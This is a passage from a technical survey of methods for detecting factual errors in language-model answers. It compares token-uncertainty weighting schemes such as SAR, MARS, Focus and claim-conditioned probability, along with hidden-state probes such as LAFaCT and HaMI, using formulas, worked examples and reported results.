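4. Include plenty of misleading cases, such as numbered lists, the "one" in "one of the best-known scientists", and sentences whose truth depends on "not".

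A tagger that matches the classifier in all these tests would be the better choice for most purposes, since it needs far less computation. Any advantage the classifier has should be largest on critical words that taggers miss.

### New topics, new models and checked labels

A classifier may also do well because the test answers resemble its training data. Jin and colleagues used a model to write five questions about each Wikipedia article, but they don't report whether all five went into the same part of the dataset. If the five were separated, the classifier may have seen names and dates from the test answers during training. Keeping all the questions about an article together would prevent this. Testing on whole subjects left out of training, such as medicine or law, would be stricter.

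Dubanowska and colleagues show that hallucination detectors can do much worse on a new dataset. A simple probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on other RAGTruth answers, but 0.51 on SQuAD. Critical tokens may be easier to recognise in unfamiliar text, since a classifier doesn't need to know whether the facts are true. Jin and colleagues used their classifier with Mistral 7B as well as Llama 2, but they measured only whether the final answers were correct, not how well the classifier found critical tokens in Mistral's text.

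The test labels matter too. Jin and colleagues' labels for both training and testing came from Llama 2 70B, so their scores measure agreement with that model. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, calculate what happens to AUROC if each label has a probability p of being wrong at random:

noisy AUROC = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

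With 5 per cent of labels wrong, an AUROC of 0.91 would fall to 0.87. But the formula is exact only when positives and negatives are equal in number. If 11 per cent of tokens are critical, the same error rate would mislabel enough ordinary tokens as critical to make up 30 per cent of the positive labels, and AUROC would fall to about 0.78.

Random errors like these lower every classifier's expected score without changing which one is best, but systematic errors can change the ranking. If Llama 2 usually fails to label fields of study as critical, a classifier that correctly flags "Chemistry" will score lower than one that has learned to ignore such words. Detecting this problem requires labels that people have checked.

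The checked set also has to be large enough to score rare types of token. Gupta and Buscaldi's test data for Mistral 7B contained 11,914 tokens, but only 57 started a false span, so finding one more would raise recall by almost two percentage points. Tokens from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole answers. Treating each token as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

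## Weighting a model's uncertainty towards the tokens that matter

A model's uncertainty about the tokens it writes can be a sign that its answer is wrong, and measuring it takes little compute. The usual way to score a whole answer is to average the uncertainty of its tokens, which gives "the" as much influence as "1911". A program that could identify which tokens matter could give them more weight.

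Four methods from 2023 and 2024 are meant to weight a model's uncertainty towards the tokens that matter: SAR, MARS, Focus and claim-conditioned probability. Their designers tested them on models that are now old, and researchers mostly use them as baselines, but their failures are still informative.

### What goes wrong with a plain average

Suppose two models both reply "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911". The table gives invented probabilities for each word, treating every word as one token and ignoring punctuation.

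| Words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| won, her, in, in | 40%, 50%, 40%, 60% | 90% each |
| Marie, second, Chemistry | 95% each | 95% each |
| Curie, Nobel, Prize | 99% each | 99% each |
| 1911 | 95% | 30% |

Model A could have phrased the sentence in several ways but has little doubt about the year. Model B has settled on the phrasing but not on the year. A weighted average of their uncertainty is

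U = Σ w_t · (−log p_t)

where p_t is the probability of token t and the weights w_t add up to 1. The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 11 words | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Equal for the seven critical words, zero for the rest | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| All on "1911" | 0.05 | 1.20 |

The plain average makes Model A look almost twice as uncertain as Model B. With the weight on the critical words, Model B looks about six times as uncertain as Model A.

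Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, found the same problem in real answers. They had the model OPT-13B answer each reading-comprehension question ten times, and measured how much each token contributed to the meaning and to the total uncertainty. Tokens that contributed little to the meaning accounted for most of the uncertainty. This is partly because there are so many of them, and it doesn't show that each one is unusually uncertain. They still dominate the score, because a sum or an average counts every token.

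### SAR: remove a token and compare the meaning

Duan and colleagues' remedy, SAR (short for the paper's title), estimates how much each token matters by deleting it:

1. Delete one token from the answer.
2. Have a similarity model compare the question and answer with and without that token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the token's relevance, R_t = 1 − similarity.
4. Divide each relevance by the sum over all tokens, which gives the weight w_t = R_t / Σ R.
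5. Use these weights in the formula for U above.

They tested how well SAR separated wrong answers from right ones, using four models on trivia and science questions.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 0.644 |
| Plain sum over tokens | 0.675 |
| SAR's token weights | 0.678 |
| Comparing five sampled answers | 0.727 |
| Both together | 0.724 |

Weighting the tokens' uncertainty clearly worked better than averaging it, but adding it up did almost as well. Duan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which could fail a long answer that was right. The sum's score may be inflated as a result, because long answers also tend to have a higher sum. The biggest improvement came from comparing several answers to the same question, and adding the token weights to that did not help.

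### MARS: weight the phrase that answers the question

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, ask how much a phrase matters to the question. In "Mars is the Red Planet", the important word is "Mars" if the question was which planet has that name. The score is

P = Π p_t^(w_t), with w_t = 1/(2L) + u_t/2

where L is the number of tokens and u_t is the token's importance. The importances add up to 1, so half of the weight is always spread evenly over the answer. Taking the logarithm of P gives −U, so this is the same weighted average as before, expressed as a confidence score.

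To find u_t, Bakman and colleagues mask one phrase at a time. A model trained to grade answers then compares the masked answer with the original and estimates how likely they are to be equivalent. The lower the estimate, the more important the phrase. A further step exaggerates the differences, so if masking one phrase lowers the estimate by 0.05 more than masking another, the first phrase gets about 150 times the importance of the second.

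If "1911" received all the importance in the Curie answer, it would have a weight of 0.55 and each other word a weight of 0.05. Model A's confidence would then rise from 0.74 to 0.84, and Model B's would fall from 0.85 to 0.50.

Masking whole phrases works better than masking single tokens because the parts of a name depend on each other. With Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, AUROC was 70.2 per cent without weights, 72.5 with token-level weights and 75.1 with phrase-level weights. Giving all of a phrase's importance to its most uncertain token also gave 75.1, but giving it to the least uncertain token reduced AUROC to 69.9. Bakman and colleagues give the example of "Shakespeare", split into "Shake" and "-speare". Once the model has written "Shake", the rest is almost certain, so the probability of "-speare" is weak evidence of whether Shakespeare is the right answer.

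Across five models and three sets of questions, MARS raised the AUROC of single-answer confidence by an average of 2.8 points. Most of the gain came from TriviaQA, where it averaged about 4.9 points, compared with 1.3 on WebQA. On 415 medical questions, the gain was 0.5 points. The medical answers often needed several sentences of explanation and may not contain one phrase that determines whether they are right.

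### Focus: keep the keywords and pass uncertainty forward

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, designed their method for longer passages. Focus uses a tagger to pick out named entities of 18 types, along with all other nouns, and ignores every other word. Each of these keywords gets the score

h = −log p + 2^H

where H is the token entropy in bits. The second term is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy, so it is 1 when the model is certain and 8 when it divides its probability evenly among eight tokens.

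Focus then passes uncertainty from earlier keywords to later ones:

ĥ_i = h_i + γ · Σ_j a_ij · ĥ_j

Here a_ij is the share of attention that keyword i gives to an earlier keyword j, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a passage about the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto twice contains the false claim that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The model gives "2012" a much higher probability the second time because the false date is already in the text. But it also attends strongly to the first mention, so the formula carries over some of that mention's high score to the second.

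A third step deals with correct details that look uncertain. After "Caquatto was born in", the model could continue with a place or a year, so even the correct "1992" gets a low probability. Zhang and colleagues insert the type of each named entity before it, so that when a date comes next, the model divides most of the probability among dates. They also adjust the probabilities to favour rare words, which language models tend to treat as less likely than they are.

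### Claim-conditioned probability: ignore harmless alternatives

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, change the probabilities instead of weighting them. They distinguish three things a model can be uncertain about: which kind of fact to state next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact itself suggests an error. Their claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, tries to isolate it:

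CCP = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives that make the same kind of claim)

The word the model wrote counts in both sums. To sort the other words, a program takes the most probable alternatives, puts each in place of the original word, and has a separate model compare the two versions. If the new version implies the old one, the alternative has the same meaning. If the new version contradicts the old one, the alternative makes the same kind of claim with a different value. If it does neither, the alternative makes a different kind of claim, and the program leaves it out.

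Suppose that Model A's main alternative to "won", at 40 per cent, was "received", at 35 per cent. Both words mean the same here, so CCP is 1 and the apparent uncertainty disappears. Now suppose that Model B's probabilities for the last word were:

- "1911", 30 per cent
- "1903", 20 per cent
- "recognition", 40 per cent, as in "in recognition of her work on radium"

"1903" contradicts "1911", while "recognition" is a different kind of claim, so CCP is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6. Model B's uncertainty was partly about the year and partly about whether to mention one at all.

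Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the CCPs of all the words in a claim and subtract the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. In their example biography of Madonna, this flags a false number of Grammy Awards, while the same calculation with ordinary probabilities flags a true claim.

Function words always get a CCP of 1. Fadeeva and colleagues identify them with a standard list that includes "not", so a wrong "not" adds nothing to the score. Focus also misses this error, since "not" is neither a noun nor a named entity.

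### Five scores on the same biographies

Yeh and colleagues tested three of these methods, along with two simpler scores, on the hand-checked biographies in HalluEntity. The task was to find the false units in a text rather than judge whole answers. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities in this comparison came from Llama 3 8B, which read the finished text. "Likelihood" here means −log p for each token.

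| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Likelihood's AUPRC is barely above the chance level of 0.15. Flagging every unit would give an F1 of 0.26, the same as CCP's best result. Focus did much better than the others, but even at its best threshold, more than 60% of the units it flagged were true. Yeh and colleagues chose each threshold using the test data, so the F1 scores are somewhat inflated.

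In tests with 17 models, the choice of score affected the results more than the choice of model used to supply the probabilities. Moving to a larger model of the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01. The one exception was Focus with Gemma 2, where AUROC was 0.12 higher with the 27-billion-parameter version than with the 9-billion one.

A weakness of this comparison is that one model scores another's text. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this because the probabilities can be a poor match for the text. If Llama gives a film title a low probability, this shows that Llama would probably have written something else, not that ChatGPT was unsure. CCP might do better with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, as in Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, where it beat simpler scores for seven models.

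Focus's advantage is also smaller when the task is to judge whole outputs. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared the methods on 12 datasets covering summaries, translations and answers to questions. Focus averaged 0.392, perplexity (a version of the plain average) 0.385, and CCP 0.332. On TriviaQA, perplexity scored higher than Focus, 0.660 to 0.619.

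### Finding the facts without finding the errors

SAR missed many false names because deleting part of a name often changes very little. One biography places a politician in the town of Santa Cruz several times. Yeh and colleagues explain that removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a later mention hardly affects the similarity score, so both words get a low weight. "Marie Curie" has the same problem, since "Curie" alone identifies her. MARS avoids some of this by masking whole phrases, but Yeh and colleagues did not test MARS.

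Deletion is also a poor substitute for the test that defines a critical token. Deleting "1911" from the Curie sentence makes it less informative but leaves it true, while replacing "1911" with "1903" makes it false.

Focus had the opposite problem and flagged too many names. In the biography of Taral Hicks, it correctly ignored words like "is" and "to" but gave high scores to "American" and "A Bronx Tale", both accurate. Its formula exaggerates harmless uncertainty about which film to name first. With 50 equally likely titles, the first term of h is 3.9 and the second is 50.

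Passing uncertainty forward helped Focus find errors that likelihood had missed at the end of a sentence in a biography of the footballer Fernandinho. But it also led to more false flags on true words late in a sentence. The formula could produce this effect even in a text with no uncertainty, because a keyword that the model is certain about has h = 1, not zero. If each keyword attended only to the one before and γ were 0.9, the value Yeh and colleagues used, the scores would be 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead pass uncertainty along the relations between entities, which might avoid some of these false flags.

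Part of Focus's success seems to come from the keyword filter alone. Yeh and colleagues' error rates for different classes of word let us estimate how well a rule would do if it flagged every noun, name and number, regardless of probability. It would flag about 40 per cent of all words and nearly three-fifths of the false ones, for an AUROC of about 0.61. This estimate counts words instead of units, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it suggests that a word's type may be at least as useful as its likelihood.

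However, a filter can't distinguish a true date from a false one. Weighting removes the uncertainty that comes from phrasing and leaves the model's uncertainty about names and numbers. This uncertainty can be high for a true film title and low for a false date that the model has already repeated. Yeh and colleagues conclude that token probabilities don't separate true and false content well enough to base a detector on them.

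Sampling more answers doesn't fully solve this. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities from several answers with a measure of how much their meanings differ, but errors that a model makes confidently every time are still hard to identify with this method.

### An encoder that finds the answer by itself

SAR relies on a similarity model trained for other purposes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi show why this can fail. They took 1,000 correct answers and had a model rewrite only the key fact in each, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A general-purpose encoder, which turns a text into a vector, mostly measured whether the two sentences were about the same thing, and gave the true and false versions an average similarity of 0.91.

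They therefore trained an encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones:

1. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3,160 questions ten times each.
2. Another model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference.
3. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. Training moved two right answers to a question closer together and pushed a wrong answer to the same question away.

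The loss for each group of three answers is

L = max(0, sim(right, wrong) − sim(right, other right) + 0.2)

where sim is the similarity of two answers' vectors. Wrong answers to the same question often share most of their wording with the right ones, so the encoder has to rely on the words that differ. After training, the average similarity of the 1,000 pairs fell to 0.45.

This encoder also provides weights for single tokens. It represents an answer by averaging its token vectors, so a token with a longer vector has more influence on the result. Dividing the length of each token's vector by the sum of the lengths gives weights for the token entropies H_t:

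w_t = ‖h_t‖ / Σ ‖h‖, U = Σ w_t · H_t

To check whether the right tokens got the most weight, the researchers examined 232 correct trivia answers from Mistral 7B. The token with the highest weight was part of the correct answer in 167 of them (72 per cent), compared with an expected 3.9 per cent for a randomly chosen token. The encoder learned this without token labels, although its training required knowing which whole answers were right.

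The result is striking, but it covers only correct answers that contained exactly one accepted version of the reference answer. It doesn't show how often the highest weight falls on the error in a wrong answer, which matters more for detecting errors.

The weights raised the mean AUROC of token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678 over 18 combinations of models and datasets. The averages for each dataset vary much more (the first three consist of questions about images):

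| Dataset | Equal weights | Encoder's weights |
|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| OKVQA | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| VizWiz | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| WebQuestions | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.699 |

All three models tested on HotpotQA showed the decline. The paper doesn't explain why, but HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. If a model is unsure about the director, its uncertainty may show in the words before the final answer, and weights concentrated on the birthplace would make those words count less. The encoder learned from simpler questions, where this would rarely matter.

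When the researchers instead used the same encoder to compare 20 sampled answers, the best method had a mean AUROC of 0.759. Weighting the tokens of a single answer takes much less compute, but it improves on plain token entropy by only about a third as much.

For short answers, a program might not need an encoder. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure the entropy of only the first token that carries the content of the answer, such as "Shake" in "Shakespeare". On two sets of trivia questions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this did as well as or slightly better than checking how well ten sampled answers agreed. Combining the two signals added little. Gabriel and Wang note that the method is limited when a model is confidently wrong, and in long texts, which have no single answer token to measure.

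### Do the selected tokens' probabilities matter?

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions a basic assumption of this approach, that the score is useful because of the selected tokens' probabilities. The paper examines UQAC, a method for long mathematical solutions that starts from the final answer, follows the model's attention back to the tokens that contributed to it, and multiplies their probabilities.

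The researchers kept UQAC's selected tokens but replaced their probabilities, first with the average token probability of the whole solution, and then with a single constant for each model and dataset. Both changes generally improved calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). With a constant, the score depends only on how many tokens the method selects. If the constant is 0.97, for example, a solution with 20 selected tokens gets a confidence of 0.54, and one with 60 gets 0.16.

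Li and colleagues then also replaced the way tokens are selected. Their method counts the tokens at which two models' predictions of what comes next differ strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. The table shows averages over eight models and four sets of mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

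| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Average token probability of the whole solution | 42.4% |
| UQAC | 30.8% |
| UQAC's tokens with the solution's average probability | 23.6% |
| Count of disagreements | 13.0% |

Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better detection of errors. Halving every confidence score could greatly improve calibration without changing which answers look most doubtful. Averaging the probabilities of UQAC's tokens gave a mean AUROC of 66.7 per cent, compared with about 73 to 74 per cent for scores that use every token in the solution and 75.3 per cent for counting disagreements.

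The finding also applies less directly to SAR and MARS. Their weights add up to 1, so if every token had the same probability, every answer would get the same score, however many tokens mattered. Any improvement over the plain average must come from differences between the tokens' probabilities. The finding applies more directly to CCP, which multiplies the values for all the words in a claim. If every content word has a CCP of 0.95, a claim with two such words has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with eight has 0.34. Repeating Li and colleagues' replacement test on factual claims would show how much of CCP's performance comes from the length of the claim.

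## Judging an answer from hidden states at its critical tokens

Token probabilities are little help in detecting errors when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. Hidden states carry far more information, so a probe that reads them may find errors that uncertainty scores miss. How well the probe works depends heavily on which tokens' hidden states it reads.

### Where to read

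Earlier probes usually read the last token of an answer, since that token can draw on everything before it. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues compared this with other positions. They had four models, two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained linear probes to predict the mark from the hidden state at a single token. These are some of the AUROC scores for the versions trained to follow instructions:

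| Token the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

In the Curie reply, the last exact answer token is the final piece of "1911". The signal was already strong just after the question and faded as the model wrote. It then peaked at the exact answer tokens and partly recovered near the end. The last token of the exact answer worked better than the first, which makes sense because a name or date isn't complete until its last token.

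The advantage is not universal. For the plain version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions, judging from the hidden state at the exact answer token scored 0.84, compared with 0.83 at the last token. Using the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.85.

In trivia replies, the search for the exact answer tokens also starts from the correct answer, and anyone who has that doesn't need a probe. The scores of probes that read these tokens therefore show what a probe could do if something else located the tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls the procedure impractical and reads the last token of the first sentence instead, because models often state the answer early. That works well for the Curie reply, where the first sentence ends right after "1911", but less well for a reply whose first sentence names Hartford and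 then describes it.

Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small system to find the exact answer tokens. A critical-token classifier could do much of this because it doesn't need the right answer, but it would also mark "Marie" and "Chemistry".

Their probes also transferred badly. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely predicted correctness better than the lowest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) among the exact answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as trivia questions and questions about film roles.

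### Where the signal comes from

Why would the hidden state at "1911" show whether the year is right? Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, propose two sources: information that flows from the question to the answer, and information in the answer alone. They tried to separate the two in 12 models:

1. Have GPT-4o find the words in the question that name its subject and the property asked about, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".
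2. Train a probe to classify answers as true or false.
3. Stop later tokens from attending to those words, and run the probe again.
4. If the probe's verdict changes, call the example question-anchored. If not, call it answer-anchored.

The probe's output changed a lot in the first group and hardly at all in the second. This is partly true by definition, so two further tests are more informative. In one, the researchers took correct answers and swapped in the subject of a different question, which should make the answers wrong. The probe's verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones. In the other, they removed the question, and the verdicts on answer-anchored examples stayed almost the same.

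Oddly, a probe can judge an answer without the question, even though an answer like "Columbia" is the capital of only one U.S. state. If an answer restates the question, the probe can still judge the whole claim. With a bare name, it may be relying on something that is only correlated with errors, such as how obscure the name is.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to involve better-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question-anchored signal dominates for facts the model has stored, and the answer-anchored signal for facts it lacks. But blocking the question might simply make the probe classify nearly every answer as false, in which case almost all the flips would be from true to false. The question-anchored group would then consist mostly of correct answers, even if there were only one kind of signal. Counting the flips in each direction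 would test this.

The distinction was useful in practice, whatever its cause. On four sets of questions, an ordinary probe at the last exact answer token of Llama 3 8B had a mean AUROC of 79.7 per cent. Using a separate probe for each group raised it to 83.3 per cent. Strengthening or weakening the answer's attention to the question, depending on the predicted group, raised it to 86.0 per cent. These gains also depend on having the exact tokens, which GPT-4o located correctly in 96.6 per cent of the cases checked by hand.

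### LAFaCT: from a verdict back to the tokens

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAFaCT*, avoid asking another model where the answer is. Their method first makes a rough judgement of the whole reply, then works out which tokens that judgement depended on, and finally makes a second judgement from those tokens:

1. Train a small neural network, the first classifier, to predict whether a reply is true from the hidden state of its last token, taken from the model's middle layer.
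2. Use an attribution method called DeepLIFT to divide this classifier's output among the tokens of the reply. DeepLIFT compares the real input with a neutral one, here a row of padding tokens, and traces the difference in output back to each token's input vector.
3. Turn the results into scores that add up to 1.
4. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, adding one at a time until their scores add up to at least 0.8.
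5. Pass the middle-layer hidden states of these tokens, in order, through a recurrent network that reads in both directions and produces one vector for the reply.
6. Compare this vector with those of the training replies. Find the five most similar true replies and the five most similar false ones, and choose the label with the higher average similarity.

The scores in step 3 are

S_i = ‖a_i‖, C_i = exp(S_i) / Σ exp(S_j)

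where a_i is the vector of attributions for token i. Taking its length discards the signs, so a token gets a high score whether it made the reply look true or false. In this respect the score is closer to a critical-token label than to a hallucination label.

Training the recurrent network uses groups of three replies, two with the same label and one with the other. The loss is

L = max(0, cos θ_n − cos(θ_p + 0.25))

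where θ_p is the angle between the vectors of the two replies with the same label, and θ_n is the angle between one of them and the third. The loss reaches zero once θ_n exceeds θ_p by at least 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

On Llama 2 7B, LAFaCT added 5.6 per cent to the time needed to generate a reply, while a method that samples several replies and compares them added 140 per cent.

### How much the selection adds

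On five sets of questions, LAFaCT had a mean AUROC of 86.34 per cent with Llama 2 7B. The best competing method, MIND, combines the last token's hidden state with an average over all tokens, and it reached 83.16 per cent. LAFaCT's lead was largest on mathematics and medical questions, where replies average more than 100 tokens. On TriviaQA, where replies are a few tokens long, LAFaCT scored 85.76 per cent, slightly below another method's 85.89 per cent. These results are consistent with the benefit coming from ignoring irrelevant tokens.

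Wang and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing the tokens. These are the AUROC scores with Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Tokens used | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.97 | 83.50 |
| Last only | 84.61 | 82.14 |
| Chosen by entropy | 82.77 | 82.41 |
| Chosen by importance to the meaning, as in SAR | 85.02 | 84.34 |
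| Chosen by attribution | 88.23 | 87.07 |

Choosing tokens by entropy was hardly better than using all of them on TruthfulQA, and slightly worse on GSM8K. This fits the earlier evidence that uncertain tokens are often unimportant.

Attribution was better than SAR's deletion method by about three points on both datasets. Each TruthfulQA test used a quarter of the dataset, about 204 questions, so a single AUROC near 88 has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. But the researchers averaged three random splits, and the gap was similar on the larger GSM8K, so the advantage is probably real. The comparison is uneven, though, because the attributions come from a classifier trained on replies marked true or false, about 500 for TruthfulQA and 2,900 for GSM8K, while SAR's weights use no such labels.

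That training becomes a disadvantage on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers trained LAFaCT on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, its mean AUROC fell from 86.34 to 73.66:

| Dataset left out of training | LAFaCT | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 74.92 | 69.55 |
| TriviaQA | 71.19 | 80.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.26 | 62.06 |
| GSM8K | 70.06 | 63.13 |
| MedQuad (medicine) | 76.88 | 72.31 |

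LAFaCT still did better than the other trained detectors, which averaged about 63 to 67. But on trivia questions, whose answers are closest to the simple factual ones that critical-token research mostly studies, SAR, which needs no training, beat it by more than nine points.

The paper also gives two different MedQuad scores for SAR with the same model, 72.31 here and 63.31 in the main results. SAR needs no training, so its score should be the same in both.

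### Critical to what?

Wang and colleagues call a token "fact-critical" if the first classifier relied on it, whereas the definition used so far depends on the effect of replacing the token. The two definitions pick out the same tokens only to the extent that the classifier relies on facts. On TruthfulQA, for example, true replies may often contain phrases like "there is no evidence". A classifier could learn to rely on these phrases, and attribution would then mark them whatever the reply was about. In one of the paper's examples, the words "misattributed to Einstein" get high scores in a true reply about a quotation that Einstein never said. These words carry the claim, but they are also typical of replies that correct a misconception.

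The researchers checked their scores by asking GPT-4 to pick out the key tokens in TruthfulQA replies. These tokens had clearly higher scores than the rest. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to pick words that state the main factual claim or contain an error, which combines two kinds of label that need to be kept separate. A high score on a wrong word could mean that the method finds important words or that it finds mistakes. A more direct test would be to replace the high-scoring tokens and check whether the reply's correctness changes.

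It is also unclear how selective the method is. The paper describes the selected tokens as a small subset but doesn't say how many pass the 0.8 threshold. The answer depends on how widely the raw scores S_i are spread. Suppose that a reply has 200 tokens, that all 22 critical ones have the same raw score, and that all the others share a lower one:

| Difference in raw score | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
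| 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 153 |
| 2 | 132 |
| 3 | 77 |
| 4 | 21 |

With a difference of 1 or 2, the method would keep most of the reply, including well over half of the ordinary words. Large differences may be hard to reach. The classifier outputs a probability, so the attributions should add up to no more than 1, and a raw score of 3 or 4 is possible only if large positive and negative attributions cancel out.

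The selection nevertheless seems fairly strict, at least on TruthfulQA. Selecting tokens by attribution raised AUROC by six points compared with using all of them, which would be surprising if it removed only a few. The paper's chart of scores also extends to about 17.5 per cent for a single token, far more than an even split would give in all but very short replies. If that is the maximum, the method keeps at least five tokens per reply. Counting the tokens kept would show how strict the selection is.

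### Two errors that LAFaCT missed

The paper describes two false replies that LAFaCT classified as true. The first answers a problem about the total price of three cans of soda at $1 each, two soups at $3 each, and a sandwich that costs three times as much as one soup. The model correctly calculated $3 for the soda and $6 for the soups, but then tripled the $6 to get the price of the sandwich. Its answer was therefore $18 for the sandwich instead of $9, and $27 in total instead of $18.

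LAFaCT rightly gave high scores to the tokens in the calculation. Wang and colleagues think the correct steps diluted the signal from the wrong one. Selecting critical tokens doesn't prevent this, because the numbers in the correct steps are critical too.

In the second reply, the model said that *Stegosaurus* and *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time than *T. rex* and humans. This is a common misconception. *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. LAFaCT again highlighted the relevant words, which were about time, but according to the researchers, the hidden states lacked the patterns typical of made-up answers.

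In both cases the method found the tokens that mattered but did not detect that they were wrong. A different way of combining tokens might avoid the first failure, but the second is more worrying.

### HaMI: learning which tokens look wrong

HaMI, the method in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025), combines the tokens in a way that should help with the first problem. It learns to select tokens and detect errors at the same time, using only a true-or-false label for each whole answer.

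The idea comes from multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items. A false answer must contain at least one bad token, while a true answer contains none. A small network gives every token a score from its hidden state, and the answer's score is the average of its k highest token scores, where

k = ⌊0.1 × length⌋ + 1

This gives two tokens for an answer of 10 to 19 tokens, and 21 for one of 200, which happens to be close to the 22 critical tokens in Jin and colleagues' average answer. Training minimises

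L = 1 − (score of a false answer) + (score of a true answer)

plus a penalty for large differences between neighbouring tokens. It resembles the span maximum that Obeso and colleagues use, with the whole answer treated as one span. Because only about a tenth of the scores count, correct steps should dilute a wrong one less than they would in an average over every token. They can still dilute it, since k grows with the length of the answer. In a reply of 200 tokens, the score of a single wrong token is averaged with 20 others.

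Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four sets of factual questions. The table shows mean AUROC:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe on the last token | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.770 |
| HaMI, one answer | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| HaMI, several sampled answers | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

The full version samples several answers to each question and measures what share of them have the same meaning. It multiplies every hidden state by 1 plus that share, so the states double in length when all the answers agree. For the two smaller models, this scaling improved the results more than selecting tokens did.

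A fairer test of token selection is to use only the last token and keep the rest of HaMI the same. The full method beat this version in all four comparisons, but by only 0.018 on average. The test sets had about 400 questions, so each gain is about the size of the standard error or smaller. The answers were also short, averaging between 10 and 17.5 tokens, which left little irrelevant text to ignore. Selection may help more in long answers, which this experiment didn't include.

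HaMI's training raises the scores of tokens that look wrong in false answers and lowers the scores of the most suspicious-looking tokens in true ones. A correct "1911" should therefore get a low score, although it is just as critical as an incorrect "1903", so the tokens HaMI selects aren't critical tokens in the sense used here. The highest-scoring tokens in the paper's examples are often in or near the exact answer, but the researchers didn't compare them with hand-made labels.

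HaMI lost at most 4.5 per cent of its AUROC when trained on one dataset and tested on another. This looks much better than LAFaCT's result, but all four datasets consist of factual questions, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer best between similar tasks. The agreement between sampled answers probably helps too, since it doesn't depend on the training data.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports weaker results from a tougher comparison of 22 detection methods, including HaMI. On answers that models had written from retrieved documents, every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than chance. The sample had only 500 answers, which is not much for training and testing a probe, but two probes on hidden states reached about 0.91 on another dataset of the same size. It may be harder to tell from hidden states whether an answer agrees with a document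 than whether it agrees with facts the model learned in training.

### Truth or recall?

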